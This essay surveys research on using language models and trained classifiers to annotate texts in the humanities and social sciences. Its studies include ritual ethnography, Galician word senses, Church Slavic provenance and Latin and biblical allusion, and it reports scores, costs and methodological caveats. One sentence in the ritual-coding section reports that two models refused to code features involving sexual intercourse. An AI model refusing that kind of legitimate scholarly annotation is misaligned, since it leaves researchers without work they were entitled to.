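No one appears to have repeated these ten tasks with models from 2026. The closest evidence comes from social science and computational linguistics, and it still favours training a classifier over prompting.

In *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) tested 22 models, including Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on prompts without examples. They compared the best model on each task with published 2023 scores for RoBERTa-large trained on that task. The older classifier was ahead on nine of 17 tasks, even though choosing the best of 22 models by test score favours prompting. The largest gap was in rating empathy in conversations between people offering each other support, where the classifier had a macro-F1 of 0.72 and the best prompted model 0.31. On detecting changes in word meaning,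 the best prompted model led by 0.85 to 0.62.

Šuppa and Kopčan replaced the classifiers in published studies with Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. On 46 English test sets, none from the humanities, Jev with a prompt alone matched or beat the published method 12 times. It did so in all eight cases where that method had not learned from the study's own labels, but in only four of the other 38. The sample deliberately includes many hard tasks, so prompting would probably match or beat the published method more often elsewhere.

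Jev fell short on 34 test sets, and Šuppa and Kopčan attributed 18 of these shortfalls mainly to an annotation convention that the label's name did not reveal. To test this, they added sentences stating the conventions, which raised scores by 2.5 points on average, compared with 14.4 for a full automatic search for better questions. Unstated conventions are part of the problem, but stating them recovers only a little of the loss.

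With 500 training labels and a separate set for choosing between versions, that search closed a median of 72 percent of the gap between the bare prompt and the published method. Small models such as RoBERTa, fine-tuned on the same labels, closed 59 percent. LoRA fine-tuning of Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, closed 97 percent. A scholar with a few hundred labels can therefore get much of the improvement without training a model, but fine-tuning a large open model is likely to do best.

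### Historical German and Church Slavic

A classifier trained on somebody else's texts may offer none of these advantages. Klähn, Borst-Graetz and Burghardt (2025), in *From dictionaries to LLMs*, compared three ways of deciding whether German texts are positive or negative: dictionaries that add up scores for individual words, ready-made classifiers trained on tweets and reviews, and zero-shot models that work from the category names or a written instruction. Four of the 11 datasets came from the humanities, including speeches from Lessing's plays and sentences from a Berlin stock-exchange newspaper of 1872 to 1930.

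The dictionaries did poorly, and the ready-made classifiers transferred badly to the historical material. The best zero-shot model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, averaged about 97 percent of the best published score on each dataset. This does not show near-parity with training, because for three of the four humanities datasets the best published score did not come from a fine-tuned BERT-type model. The exception was the newspaper, for which earlier researchers had labelled just 772 sentences, and there the fine-tuned model beat every zero-shot one. Despite the high average, the gap was large on posts about the German railways, where a fine-tuned model scored 85.1 percent and the best model in the study scored 63.7 percent.

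For some historical languages, a model without fine-tuning may know too little for a prompt to work at all. In *Instruction Finetuning to Attribute Language Stage, Dialect, and Provenance Region*, Lendvai, Reichel and colleagues (2025) used LoRA to fine-tune Vikhr, a 7-billion-parameter model built for modern Russian, to identify where and when Church Slavic texts were written. Their collection of texts in Church Slavic, a liturgical language used since the ninth century, had about 74,000 snippets, mostly around ten words long. The table gives macro-averaged F1.

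| What the model had to identify | Before fine-tuning | After | After, on noisy text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage of the language (3) | 0.210 | 0.985 | 0.958 |
| Dialect (2) | 0.380 | 0.972 | 0.908 |
| Region (9) | 0.065 | 0.828 | 0.644 |
| All three together (11 combinations) | 0.026 | 0.846 | 0.659 |

For the noisy version, Lendvai and colleagues altered 15 percent of the characters to imitate errors in automatic transcription, such as misplaced spaces and swapped letter variants. Letter variants often indicate a text's region, which is probably why the noise affected region classification most. Some of the other mistakes were unavoidable, since a phrase like "And he said to them" could come from almost any gospel manuscript.

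The gain is large enough to show that fine-tuning helped, but the scores probably overstate how well the model would do on a new manuscript. Except in the existing treebanks (collections of grammatically annotated text), the training and test snippets were drawn at random from the same sources. The only Serbian source was one service book, so the model could score highly on "Serbia" by recognising that book. A fairer test would keep whole manuscripts out of training. The experiment also does not show what a stronger model could do with good examples, because the baseline was Vikhr with no examples.

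### Labels, computing and control

The extra labels for training can take up much of an expert's time. Šuppa and Kopčan's procedure used between 876 and 1,500 labels for training and for choosing between versions, which would take 15 to 25 hours at one minute per label. Bamman and colleagues divided most of their collections roughly into thirds for training, development and testing. A scholar who did the same with 900 labels would train on only about 300.

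Computing is usually cheaper than this. Bamman and colleagues paid $164.49 to run GPT-4o on about 10,500 test texts, or 1.6 cents each. Training RoBERTa took between ten minutes and eight and a half hours per task, including 50 trials with different settings. By September 2026, Ibrahim and Zaki were paying between 4 cents and $7.90 per thousand texts for ordinary language models, so labelling 100,000 similar texts would cost between $4 and $790. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) reports that, at scale, prompting can cost up to a hundred times as much as running a small classifier. The difference matters for a newspaper archive with millions of articles, but much less for the variants in one edition.

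A large model can also label the training texts for a small one. Suslov and Hashimoto (2026), in *Distilling Literary Sentiment from LLM Annotations into an Ordinal BERT Model*, had Gemma 4 31B rate 10,889 sentences of fiction from 1 (very negative) to 10 (very positive), then trained BERT models on the ratings. They tested Gemma and the BERT models on Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*. The largest BERT ordered the sentences nearly as well as Gemma, with a Kendall's tau (another rank correlation) of 0.589 against 0.604. On the 305 sentences that readers found clearly positive or negative, a mid-sized BERT was off by 0.73 points on average and Gemma by 1.12. Over the whole novel, though, always answering 5 gave a smaller average error than any of the models, because 84 percent of the sentences were close to neutral.

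*CzechTopic* (2026) likewise reports that BERT models trained on labels from GPT-5 mini beat GPT-5 mini itself at judging whether a historical Czech text contains a given topic. This method saves running costs, but the trained model cannot learn an expert's private convention if the large model's labels don't reflect it. Gemma rated sentences about death and violence too negatively even when the context was positive, and a model trained on its ratings may do the same.

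If the software stays the same, a saved classifier will give the same labels next year, and an open language model on the scholar's own computer will give nearly the same ones. A scholar who uses a commercial service depends on the provider for this consistency. When Šuppa and Kopčan sent Jev identical requests twice, 173 of 6,324 labels changed. Training results also vary from run to run. On one task about the order of events in news reports, their small fine-tuned models averaged 31 points over three runs, with a standard deviation of 9.5. Scholars who train a classifier should therefore publish the trained model as well as the instructions for making it.

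Running a model locally also keeps unpublished transcriptions private, but it requires suitable hardware. Klähn and colleagues needed about 148 gigabytes of graphics memory for the largest Llama, about 24 for models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and less than 8 for a BERT model, which would run on a modern laptop.

Prompting is most clearly better when the categories are still changing. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (2026) notes that prompting lets researchers try out categories that existing tools lack. An editor who decides to split the category "several words" into small additions and rewritten phrases can change two sentences in a prompt and rerun it the same afternoon. With a classifier, she would have to relabel every training example in the old category and train again. Either way, she would have to relabel her test set. It often makes sense to settle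 the codebook by prompting, then train a classifier if the remaining errors justify the labelling.

### When the classifier itself is the evidence

Bamman and colleagues list six uses of classification in cultural analytics, and accurate labels are the main aim in only some of them. Besides labelling texts in bulk, scholars use classifiers to find passages for close reading, such as passages where nineteenth-century writers describe machines as alive. Prompting and training a classifier can both work for this purpose.

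In other studies, such as Long and So's work on misclassified haiku, the classifier's behaviour is the evidence. Scholars have also looked at which features predict a category, and tested whether features suggested by a theory can separate narrative from other prose. Some have taken high accuracy as a sign that a category is coherent. Thompson and Mimno found that a program could learn to recognise Dada images, and argued that Dada is therefore a real artistic grouping. Underwood, Bamman and Lee found that over time it became harder to predict a character's gender from the character's actions and attributes, and took this to mean that the gender distinction had become less stable.

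A linear model trained only on the corpus suits such arguments because a scholar can see how much weight it gives each word. A prompted model also draws on what critics have written about Dada or haiku, so its success may reflect their opinions as much as any pattern in the works. GPT-4o can still be used to generate hypotheses. Given poems labelled only 0 and 1, it described the haiku as concise and full of natural imagery, much as Long and So had. But it also listed references to royalty as a mark of sentences expressing anticipation, which was probably an accident of the examples it was given.

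## Interpretive coding compared with experts

Many categories in the humanities depend on what a passage means, what an action was for or how sure a speaker sounds. In published tests, language models' results on such judgments range from very poor to nearly perfect. The results were worst when Goodall and colleagues gave seven models descriptions of rituals, and best when linguists asked a model about a single word.

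### Seven models and 121 features of ritual

Anthropologists built the larger of the two ritual datasets to test a theory that rituals tend to be either rare and intensely emotional or frequent and calm. In *Ritual morphospace revisited*, Kapitány, Kavanagh and Whitehouse (2020) ask the more general question of whether the diversity of ritual can be reduced to a few dimensions. Both questions require recording the same features for hundreds of rituals. Of the 115 features in the larger dataset, 100 are either present or absent. The other 15 require a choice among several types or grades, such as a grade from 0 to 5 for emotional arousal. The smaller dataset adds six kinds of synchronous behaviour.

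Goodall and colleagues prompted the models in three ways. They asked about one feature at a time, asked about a whole group of related features at once, or took the most common answer from ten runs of the group prompt. They used the third method only on the open models because of its cost. The table gives each model's best F1 on each dataset, with the precision and recall for the first F1 score.

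| Model | F1, 115 features | Precision | Recall | F1, six synchrony features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.415 | 0.358 | 0.640 | 0.335 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.411 | 0.339 | 0.718 | 0.545 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.394 | 0.328 | 0.658 | 0.512 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.371 | 0.289 | 0.728 | 0.538 |
| Qwen 3 (4 billion parameters) | 0.254 | 0.205 | 0.648 | 0.462 |
| Perplexity Sonar | 0.233 | 0.187 | 0.436 | 0.337 |
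| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 0.180 | 0.199 | 0.269 | 0.334 |

Llama with the first prompt had the lowest score, 0.12. The paper gives two figures for the highest. Its main text reports 0.41 for the best combination of model and prompt, but later compares a baseline of 0.02 with "0.47 for the best LLM configuration". No combination in its full results reaches 0.47. The supplement calls 0.47 the "mean best-model F1", so it is apparently the average from picking the best model separately for each feature. A researcher could only choose models this way after seeing the test results, so 0.41 is the figure to use.

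DeepSeek ranked first on the larger dataset and close to last on the smaller one, where it missed about 70 percent of the synchronous behaviour. Both datasets used the same texts, so a model's rank on one set of features is a poor predictor of its rank on another.

### Easy features, hard features and the direction of errors

The best models scored above 0.60 on the purpose of a ritual, such as a funeral or an initiation, and on movement and sound, such as dancing and singing. Ethnographers usually state these features outright. Scores fell below 0.30 for psychological discomfort, level of arousal and the form of the ritual, which a reader has to infer. The low scores for arousal are a problem for the theory behind the dataset, because arousal is one of the theory's two main variables.

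Most models marked too many features as present. With the first prompt, GPT-5 Nano found 79 percent of the features that the expert had recorded, but more than three-quarters of its "present" labels were wrong. When related features were asked about together, the models marked fewer as present. Claude's precision rose from 0.25 to 0.33, while its recall fell from 0.76 to 0.66. On the synchrony features, Llama reported more than 98 percent of the absent behaviours as present. Claude and Perplexity also refused to answer questions about features involving sexual intercourse.

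Longer excerpts produced more false positives. For each standard deviation of extra length (on a logarithmic scale), the odds that a model correctly rejected an absent feature fell by 42 percent. A model that rejects 80 percent of absent features in a text of average length (odds of 4 to 1) would reject about 70 percent in a text one standard deviation longer (2.3 to 1). The odds of detecting a feature that was present rose by only 8 percent. Longer descriptions contain more real evidence, but also more passing remarks that a model can mistake for evidence.

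The models also disagreed with one another. On the synchrony features, the average kappa between pairs of models was 0.23, compared with 0.57 between the human coders. Goodall and colleagues infer that models interpret ambiguous descriptions in systematically different ways and that combining them would help little. But the average includes Llama, which answered "present" almost regardless of the text, and Perplexity, which was not given the excerpts. Its prompt gave only the name of the ritual, the culture and the source, with an instruction to search the web. Among the other five models, the average kappa was 0.42. Excluding DeepSeek as well raises it to 0.50, not far below the human figure.

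### How well the expert labels support the conclusion

Goodall and colleagues conclude that language models cannot yet replace human experts in this work, and that "human expertise remains indispensable" for features requiring interpretation. The first conclusion is well supported for these models and prompts, because nearly two-thirds of the "present" labels disagree with the expert, and a dataset with that much disagreement needs checking line by line. The second conclusion goes further than the evidence, partly because of the expert labels themselves.

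One person coded nearly all of the larger dataset, so any feature that this coder overlooked counts as a false positive when a model finds it. If a feature is present in 100 texts and the coder recorded it in 50, a flawless model would mark all 100 and have a recall of 1, a precision of 0.50 and an F1 of 0.67. Scores on this dataset may therefore have a maximum well below 1, and that maximum is unknown. Coders are also more likely to overlook features in long texts, which could explain some of the extra false positives there. Overlooked features cannot explain the low recall, however, because the best-scoring configuration missed 36 percent of what the coder did record.

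The smaller dataset gives some idea of how much people overlook. Goodall and colleagues report that its coders had an average false positive rate of 4 percent and an average false negative rate of 51 percent. The second figure is slightly higher than their own agreement statistics allow. If two coders have an F1 of F against each other, the largest share of one coder's "present" labels that the other can have missed is

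2(1 − F) / (2 − F)

This averages 49 percent over the six features, and only if the second coder never marked anything the first had not. The limit is 10 percent for singing and about 75 percent for marching, so most of the omissions must have been in the vaguer categories.

The main text compares the models' F1 with the human coders' kappa. The supplement allows a fairer comparison because it reports the two coders' "positive agreement", which is the same quantity as F1 between them.

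| Synchronous behaviour | Kappa, two coders | F1, two coders | Best F1, model against agreed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singing | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Dancing | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Praying | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| Chanting | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Marching | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Other rhythmic movement | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.46 |

The best model scored below the coders' level of agreement on the three features they agreed about most, and slightly above it on the other three. The last column favours the models because it shows the best of up to 18 combinations for each feature, scored against labels that two people had discussed. The single best combination averaged 0.55 across the six features, compared with 0.64 for the coders. That gap is real, but much smaller than comparing 0.41 with a perfect score would suggest.

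Goodall and colleagues also argue that human agreement sets an approximate ceiling on the models' performance, citing a correlation of 0.61 between the coders' kappa and the models' average F1. With only six features, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.40 to 0.95, so the data are compatible with no relation. Differences in how common the features were could also produce some of the correlation, because rarity tends to lower both F1 and kappa. The agreement figures imply that the coders recorded singing and dancing each in about a third of the rituals, and marching in about 5 percent.

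The choice of models and prompts is also open to objection. Llama and Qwen are small enough to run on a laptop, and GPT-5 Nano was the smallest version of GPT-5, so the lowest scores reflect the use of small models. But the four strongest models all scored between 0.37 and 0.42 despite large differences in size, which suggests that a larger model of the same generation would not have solved the problem. The zero-shot prompts, with their short definitions, are a more serious limitation. Goodall and colleagues acknowledge that a detailed codebook might have narrowed the gap, but say they lacked the capacity to write one for 115 features. Researchers who reported more favourable results put most of their effort into writing the codebook.

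### A Galician noun with two senses

In standard Galician, *pobo* means "people", either a nation or the common people. Under the influence of Spanish, it can also mean a village or town. To study where this second use occurs, a linguist first has to find it among thousands of ordinary cases. *Large language models as first-pass filters for corpus annotation* (Míguez-Rego 2026) tested whether a model could make the first selection. Three linguists, all native speakers and one of them Míguez-Rego, sorted 300 lines from a corpus into "keep" and "discard". Their Fleiss's kappa was 0.66. They kept 37 lines by majority vote.

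The codebook defined the senses of *pobo*, gave two examples of each and stated what to do in doubtful cases. Annotators had to keep a line if *pobo* could refer to a settlement, even if another meaning was also possible or the line was too short to tell. The codebook emphasised phrases such as *o pobo de Santa Comba*, which can mean the town or its inhabitants. The word means the inhabitants if the *pobo* gives somebody a blank cheque, and the town if somebody bottles water there.

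Míguez-Rego gave the same instructions to four Claude models, with and without another 100 labelled lines.

| Model | Labelled lines in prompt | Missed, of 37 | Wrongly kept, of 263 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 0 | 14 | 0 | 0.77 |
| Sonnet 4 | 100 | 15 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Opus 4 | 0 | 6 | 17 | 0.73 |
| Opus 4 | 100 | 1 | 26 | 0.73 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 5 | 18 | 0.74 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 7 | 19 | 0.70 |
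| Opus 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 28 | 0.73 |
| Opus 4.5 | 100 | 0 | 11 | 0.87 |

Seven of the eight F1 scores lie between 0.70 and 0.77, but the errors behind them are very different. Sonnet 4 never kept a line wrongly and lost more than a third of the ones that mattered, as if it had ignored the rule about doubtful cases. Opus 4.5 lost none. Since the linguist will check every kept line but never look at the discarded ones, Míguez-Rego prefers F2, which gives recall more weight:

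F2 = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall)

By this measure, Opus 4.5 without examples scores 0.87 and Sonnet 4 only 0.67, although Sonnet 4 has the higher F1. The 100 labelled lines greatly improved the precision of Opus 4.5, made Opus 4 keep more lines of both kinds, and made both Sonnet models slightly worse.

The best result, from Opus 4.5 with examples, compares well with the linguists' own. Based on the published counts of unanimous and split votes, an average annotator missed 3.3 of the 37 lines and wrongly kept 9.3 of the others, for an F1 of about 0.84 against the majority label. Opus 4.5 missed none and wrongly kept 11. The annotators had an advantage in this comparison because each one's vote counted towards the majority label.

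However, Míguez-Rego developed the prompt on these same 300 lines. He revised it against the linguists' labels until one model's recall passed 95 percent, and used the difficult lines to write extra guidance. The 4.5 models came out later and received the same prompt, including that guidance. His statement that filtering loses no information also rests on only 37 relevant lines. Even with all 37 found, the 95 percent confidence interval for recall extends down to about 0.91. At that recall, filtering the full set of 6,293 lines would lose about 70 of the roughly 776 relevant ones he expects. Even so, a linguist who could find nine in ten of the relevant lines by reading 16 percent of the set would save a great deal of time.

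### The verb *consider* and witnesses' certainty

English speakers use *consider* to express a judgment, as in "they consider him intelligent", and to describe thinking, as in "she considered her options". In *A large-scale pipeline for LLM-assisted corpus annotation*, Morin and Marttinen Larsson (2025) used GPT-5 to separate the two uses in 99,406 lines of American English from the 1820s to the 2010s. The model then sorted the 44,527 judgments by whether the verb's complement had *as*, *to be* or neither. The two tasks took under 60 hours and cost about $104.

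The prompt for the first task turned a question about meaning into a test anyone can carry out. The model had to insert *to be* or *as* after the object and check whether the sentence still worked. "They consider him to be intelligent" works, but "she considered her options to be" does not. The prompt also covered exceptions that had caused errors in preliminary tests, such as "historically considered".

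Once the prompt was final, Morin and Marttinen Larsson checked the labels on samples from every decade and genre. In the first task, 1,440 of 1,454 labels were correct, with a kappa of 0.98. The model labelled 11 descriptions of thinking as judgments and three judgments as descriptions of thinking. One error was "people consider all mediums alike", where the model apparently treated the adverb *alike* as a judgment of the mediums. In the second task, 1,416 of 1,428 labels were correct, and most of the errors were on lines that the first task should have excluded. The labels were correct for all 246 lines with *as*.

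The accuracy is high enough that no plausible weakness in the test could reverse the result. Still, the study does not show how often a second linguist would have chosen the same labels. The only agreement it reports between two people, 98 percent on 300 lines, is on whether 15 words of context on either side were enough. The task is also close to grammar, since a grammatical test decides nearly every case. This is unlikely to be true of the emotional intensity of a ritual.

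How certain a speaker sounds can be hard to tell from grammar alone. *Must* expresses a confident guess in "he must be the thief" but an obligation in "he must pay". *Assessing the potential of using large language models for pragmatic annotation* (2025) compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with two human annotators at marking epistemic stance (expressions of how certain a speaker is) in a small corpus of Early Modern English witness depositions. The model did less well than the annotators, with a reasonable balance of precision and recall. Its agreement with them was moderate, which normally means a kappa between 0.41 and 0.60. The error analysis covers modal verbs, emphatics, verbs of certainty and communication, and adjectives and adverbs of likelihood.

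The model did about as well on the original texts as on a modernised version, so the old spelling was not the main problem. This is encouraging for historians, although English witness statements are far from the most difficult historical material, as the results on medieval Occitan showed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which dates from 2024, had reached just over 90 percent on 102 lines in Morin and Marttinen Larsson's earlier study of *consider*, so part of the improvement to 99 percent probably came from the newer model.

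### Rating the rhetoric of Revelation

Ziemińska, in *AI-assisted hermeneutics* (2026), used Gemini 2.5 Pro on the Greek text of the Book of Revelation. The model scored the text's rhetoric on eight dimensions drawn from theology, which makes this the most interpretive of the five tasks. Its scores correlated with those of human experts at 0.82 on average. The experts also agreed closely with one another, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.825.

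Unlike kappa, Pearson's correlation measures only whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, not whether they match. If experts score three passages 1, 2 and 3, and a model scores them 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is a perfect 1 although no score matches. A correlation of 0.82 is good evidence that the model can rank passages, for instance by how strongly they threaten judgment.

The correlations with expert scores are weaker evidence for the study's exegetical finding that the Beast threatens by deception rather than violence in a ratio of 12 to 1, because a ratio depends on the level of the scores. If a model scored both sides one point too high, a true ratio of 12 to 1 would become 13 to 2, or 6.5 to 1, without changing either correlation. Ziemińska also suggests that places where the model and the experts diverge can map the text's implicit theology. A divergence may also be an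 ordinary mistake, and only an independent reading of the passage can show which it is.

Revelation is also among the most discussed texts, so some of the agreement may come from commentary that the model and the experts both know. The method might work less well on a little-studied apocalypse.

### Properties that separate success from failure

The tasks with comparable scores differ in several ways at once.

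| Task | Text for each decision | Possible labels | Help in the codebook | Best F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 115 ritual features | Median 653 words | Two for most features, several for 15 | A short definition | 0.41 |
| Six synchrony features | The same texts | Two | A short definition | 0.55 |
| Sense of *pobo* | One line of a corpus | Two | Definitions, examples, a rule for doubt | 0.87 |
| Use of *consider* | About 31 words | Two | Examples, a substitution test, exceptions | 0.99 |

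The models, languages and care taken with the prompts also varied, so the table cannot show which difference mattered most. Comparisons within a single study are more informative.

The explanation with the clearest support is that models do better when the text is explicit. Given the same ritual descriptions, the same models did well on funerals and badly on arousal. The text never states which sense of *pobo* the author meant, but a nearby word such as "train" or "government" often settles it. It seems to be enough that the evidence is close to the word in question and supports only one reading.

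In the ritual data, models did worse on features with more categories. When a feature was present, the odds of a correct label were 90 percent lower if it had several grades or types than if it was a yes-or-no feature. At those odds, a model that found 70 percent of the yes-or-no features would label only 19 percent of the graded ones correctly. This exaggerates the effect of the number of categories, because many of the graded features were also the interpretive ones and because a rating of 3 where the expert gave 4 counts as completely wrong. GPT-4o succeeded with 70 folktale types and GPT-5 with three forms of complement, which suggests that models can handle many categories if each has recognisable marks, as neighbouring points on a scale of arousal do not.

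Longer inputs seem to hurt classification mainly by producing more false positives. Researchers can often shorten the input by cutting a text down to the relevant passage before asking for a label. The amount of material in one request also matters. In Morin and Marttinen Larsson's preliminary tests with 200 lines at a time, accuracy declined after roughly the first hundred.

The evidence about codebooks is only suggestive, because none of these studies tested one model with both a poor codebook and a good one on the same texts. Longer definitions do not necessarily help, since the length of a feature's definition had no clear effect on the accuracy of individual labels in the ritual data. The codebooks for *pobo* and *consider* instead resolved specific doubtful cases. The ritual codebook defined synchronous singing as singing in unison, but a fieldworker may write only that the women sang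 all night. Without a rule for that sentence, a model and an expert can both read it correctly and still give different labels.

An anthropologist could rewrite the definitions for a few difficult features, add rules for silent or ambiguous descriptions, and run the old and new versions on the same rituals with a second human coder. They could also split arousal into several plainer questions, such as whether anyone wept, bled or lost consciousness. A model would probably answer those more reliably, but someone who knows the ritual would still have to decide whether the answers amount to arousal in the theory's sense.

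## Finding quotations and allusions

Most of the tasks so far started with text that someone had already selected for labelling. A scholar looking for echoes of Virgil in Jerome has to find the passages first. Any passage of Jerome could echo any passage of Virgil, but nearly all of these pairs are unrelated, and Latinists disagree about many of the rest. A classifier that is accurate enough to classify marginal notes can be useless here.

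### How false alarms swamp the true links

True links are rare in the five test sets that Schelb and colleagues made from *Loci Similes*. Each set had about 282 passages by later authors and 565 by earlier ones, which makes about 159,500 pairs, of which 294 were true links. The classifier, XLM-RoBERTa (a multilingual relative of BERT), was fine-tuned on the links outside the test set. When it classified every pair, it found 197 of the 294 links and wrongly flagged 3,150 unrelated pairs.

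This is a false alarm rate of only 2 percent, yet just 6 percent of the flagged pairs were links. If π is the share of pairs that are true links, r the recall and f the false alarm rate, then

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

= (0.67 × 0.00184) / (0.67 × 0.00184 + 0.0198 × 0.99816) = 0.06

The test sets were also far richer in links than Latin literature is, because half the passages on each side came from known links. The full collection has 1,470 known linked pairs among 7.7 billion. At the rates measured on the test sets, the classifier would find about 985 of them and wrongly flag about 150 million other pairs. Even if the collection held a hundred times as many links as scholars have recorded, a reader would have to go through more than 1,500 flagged pairs to find each real link.

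### Retrieving candidates

Researchers therefore usually search in two steps. A fast method retrieves the most promising pairs, and a slower, more accurate one judges only those. Schelb and colleagues retrieved candidates with BM25, a standard formula that ranks passages by the words they share with the query, gives rare words more weight and corrects for length. They applied it to dictionary forms, so that *abutere* and *abutentes* counted as the same word. The table shows the results when the classifier judged only the top candidates for each later passage.

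| Candidates per passage | Pairs retrieved | True links among them | Pairs flagged by the classifier | True links among those | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,412 | 164 | 321 | 127 | 40% |
| 20 | 5,648 | 215 | 777 | 157 | 20% |
| 100 | 28,240 | 269 | 1,901 | 185 | 10% |
| All | 159,489 | 294 | 3,347 | 197 | 6% |

With five candidates per passage, two in every five flagged pairs would be real links, but a philologist would miss more than half of all the links. With 100 candidates, she would find 63 percent of the links but read nearly six times as many pairs. A real search would do worse, because BM25 chose from only about 565 earlier passages here. When it ranked all 90,546, the top 100 contained 78 percent of the verbatim references but only 29 percent of the allusions.

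Methods that compare meaning did not solve this. Most of those tested turn each sentence into a single vector, and a brief echo in a long sentence hardly affects the vector. Searching for single words works better if the reader already knows where to look. In *Augmented Close Reading for Classical Latin using BERT for Intertextual Exploration*, Gong, Gero and Schiefsky (2025) found 89 of 109 parallels from two commentaries on Lucan this way, but they chose their search words from the phrases the commentaries had singled out.

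Kovács, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieving Biblical Intertextual References in Karen Blixen's Seven Gothic Tales*, found the same difficulty in Danish. They took 189 biblical references from the commentary to a scholarly edition and ranked all 31,170 verses of the Bible for each. BM25 put the right verse in the top ten for all 26 quotations but for only 11 percent of the 109 allusions. This contrast is partly due to the study's definitions, which distinguish quotations from allusions by how many words they share with the source. Still, more than half of the editor's references share almost no wording with the Bible.

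Fine-tuning a Danish model on the editor's references raised the figure for allusions to 34 percent. Some of the gain may come from the model learning which verses are popular. Genesis 1:1 alone accounts for 13 of the references, and the same verse could appear in both the training and the test data. The choice of Bible translation also matters. A planned Danish translation replaces the soldiers' greeting "Hail, King of the Jews" with "Long live the King of the Jews", so searching it for the source of a hymn that begins "Hail" would find no match.

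A literary scholar then reviewed 30 cases where the fine-tuned model's first choice differed from the editor's, and judged seven of the model's verses relevant. For "risen from the dead", for example, the editor cites Matthew's account of the empty tomb, while the model chose a verse in Acts about God raising Jesus from the dead. Kovács and colleagues selected the 30 cases, so the proportion is weak evidence about the rest. Still, a commentary by one editor clearly leaves out defensible links.

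In *'The Order in the Horse's Heart'*, Cameron (2026) looked for echoes of the King James Bible in Cormac McCarthy's novels by pairing passages that shared rare words and having language models judge the pairs. The search recovered 62 of 115 allusions that critics had already documented. Cameron attributes most of the misses to retrieval, since in about 94 percent of those he examined, no model was shown the McCarthy passage with any biblical passage. One of these was "the city on the hill", which echoes the Sermon on the Mount in words too common to trigger a match.

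Cameron concludes that the models' literary judgment did not limit the search, since no model rejected the right pair in any case he examined. This is only partly convincing, because two other parts of his procedure did not depend on shared rare words and still failed to recover the missing allusions. In one, Claude Sonnet 4.6 read every passage for biblical language, and in the other, Gemini 3.1 Pro read each novel together with the Bible. The search also produced 234 allusions that Cameron could not find in published criticism, but he discusses only six in detail and does not estimate how many are real.

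### Judging a pair

Even when given the right pair of passages, a classifier still has to tell a borrowing from a coincidence. Schelb and colleagues' best model had an F1 of 0.78 on verbatim references, but no model scored above 0.13 on allusions. Linked passages shared about five dictionary words if the reference was verbatim and fewer than two if it was an allusion.

Shared words can also mislead. Jerome writes that, as the pagan poet says, he fears everything, even what is safe. The classifier linked this to a letter in which Cicero says *omnia timeo*, "I fear everything". The poet is Virgil, whose Dido fears *omnia tuta*, "everything, even what is safe". The distinctive word is *tuta* ("safe"), and Jerome's mention of a poet is further evidence against a prose letter.

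These were all trained classifiers, and Schelb and colleagues did not test prompted models. A large language model is trained on a much wider range of text and might be expected to detect that kind of clue. *Investigating Expert-in-the-Loop LLM Discourse Patterns for Ancient Intertextual Analysis* (Umphrey, Roberts and Roberts, 2024), an early trial, had mixed results. The researchers gave Claude 3 Opus pairs of passages in Koine Greek, the language of the New Testament, and one of the researchers judged its answers. The model recognised that an early Christian letter, 1 Clement, quotes the saying "with the measure you use, it will be measured to you" from Matthew 7, although the wording differs slightly.

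The model also labelled a passage in 1 Peter about a rejected stone as drawing on Matthew 7, where a wise man builds his house on rock. The resemblances it listed were real, but 1 Peter is openly quoting Isaiah and the Psalms there. Its answer compared the two texts in the prompt and left out the possibility that both might go back to a third. With longer passages it made cruder mistakes, such as citing words that did not exist. The answers covered how much the texts had in common and whether a link would make sense, but not whether the later author could have known the earlier text, so Umphrey and colleagues had to judge that themselves. The model is now several generations old, and the study covers too few passages to give an error rate.

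The prompt also affects how readily a model reports an allusion. Werner and Reiter (2025), in *Between Woolf and Homer*, took 20 random passages of *Mrs Dalloway* and paired each with the most and least similar passages of the *Odyssey*, as measured by vectors. GPT-4o judged all 40 pairs with two prompts. The first defined intertextuality and gave general examples, and the second added scholarship on Woolf's use of the classics, with three documented examples.

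| | General prompt | Prompt with Woolf scholarship |
|---|---|---|
| Most similar pairs judged to be linked | 2 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| Least similar pairs judged to be linked | 0 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Average rating for use of theory (1–5) | 3.24 | 3.76 |
| Average rating for textual evidence (1–5) | 3.11 | 3.15 |

With the scholarship in its prompt, GPT-4o reported six times as many links. Werner and Reiter did not check whether the links were real. The extra ones could be subtle allusions that GPT-4o missed with the general prompt, or it may have reported them because it had been told that Woolf hides Homer everywhere. The second explanation is more likely, because two annotators who did not know which prompt had produced each answer rated the expert prompt's answers as using literary theory better but offering hardly any more evidence from the text. GPT-4o also mentioned Woolf's transformation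 of the classics in 36 of its 40 answers to the expert prompt, including most of those where it found no link.

### The *Analects* in the *Book of Han*

The most thorough test so far does not use retrieval. In *Beyond Similarity*, Wang, Si and Wang (2026) looked for borrowings from the *Analects*, the collected sayings of Confucius, in the *Book of Han*, a Chinese history of the first century CE. They gave each model one whole book of the *Analects* and one whole chapter of the history at a time, and asked it to find every borrowing. Pairing all 20 books with all 120 chapters took 2,400 requests per model.

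They had good reason to avoid retrieval. About a quarter of the borrowings that the experts accepted share no three-character sequence with their source. For these, a vector search ranked the right sentence in the top ten only 61 percent of the time, even when Wang and colleagues gave it the exact words of the borrowing. In one case, an emperor's edict recalls that Confucius answered a duke by speaking of drawing in people from afar. The source in the *Analects* is "those nearby are pleased, those far away come", which the search ranked 232nd out of 1,470 sentences. The two passages share no characters, partly because the edict writes "far" and "come" with variants of the same characters.

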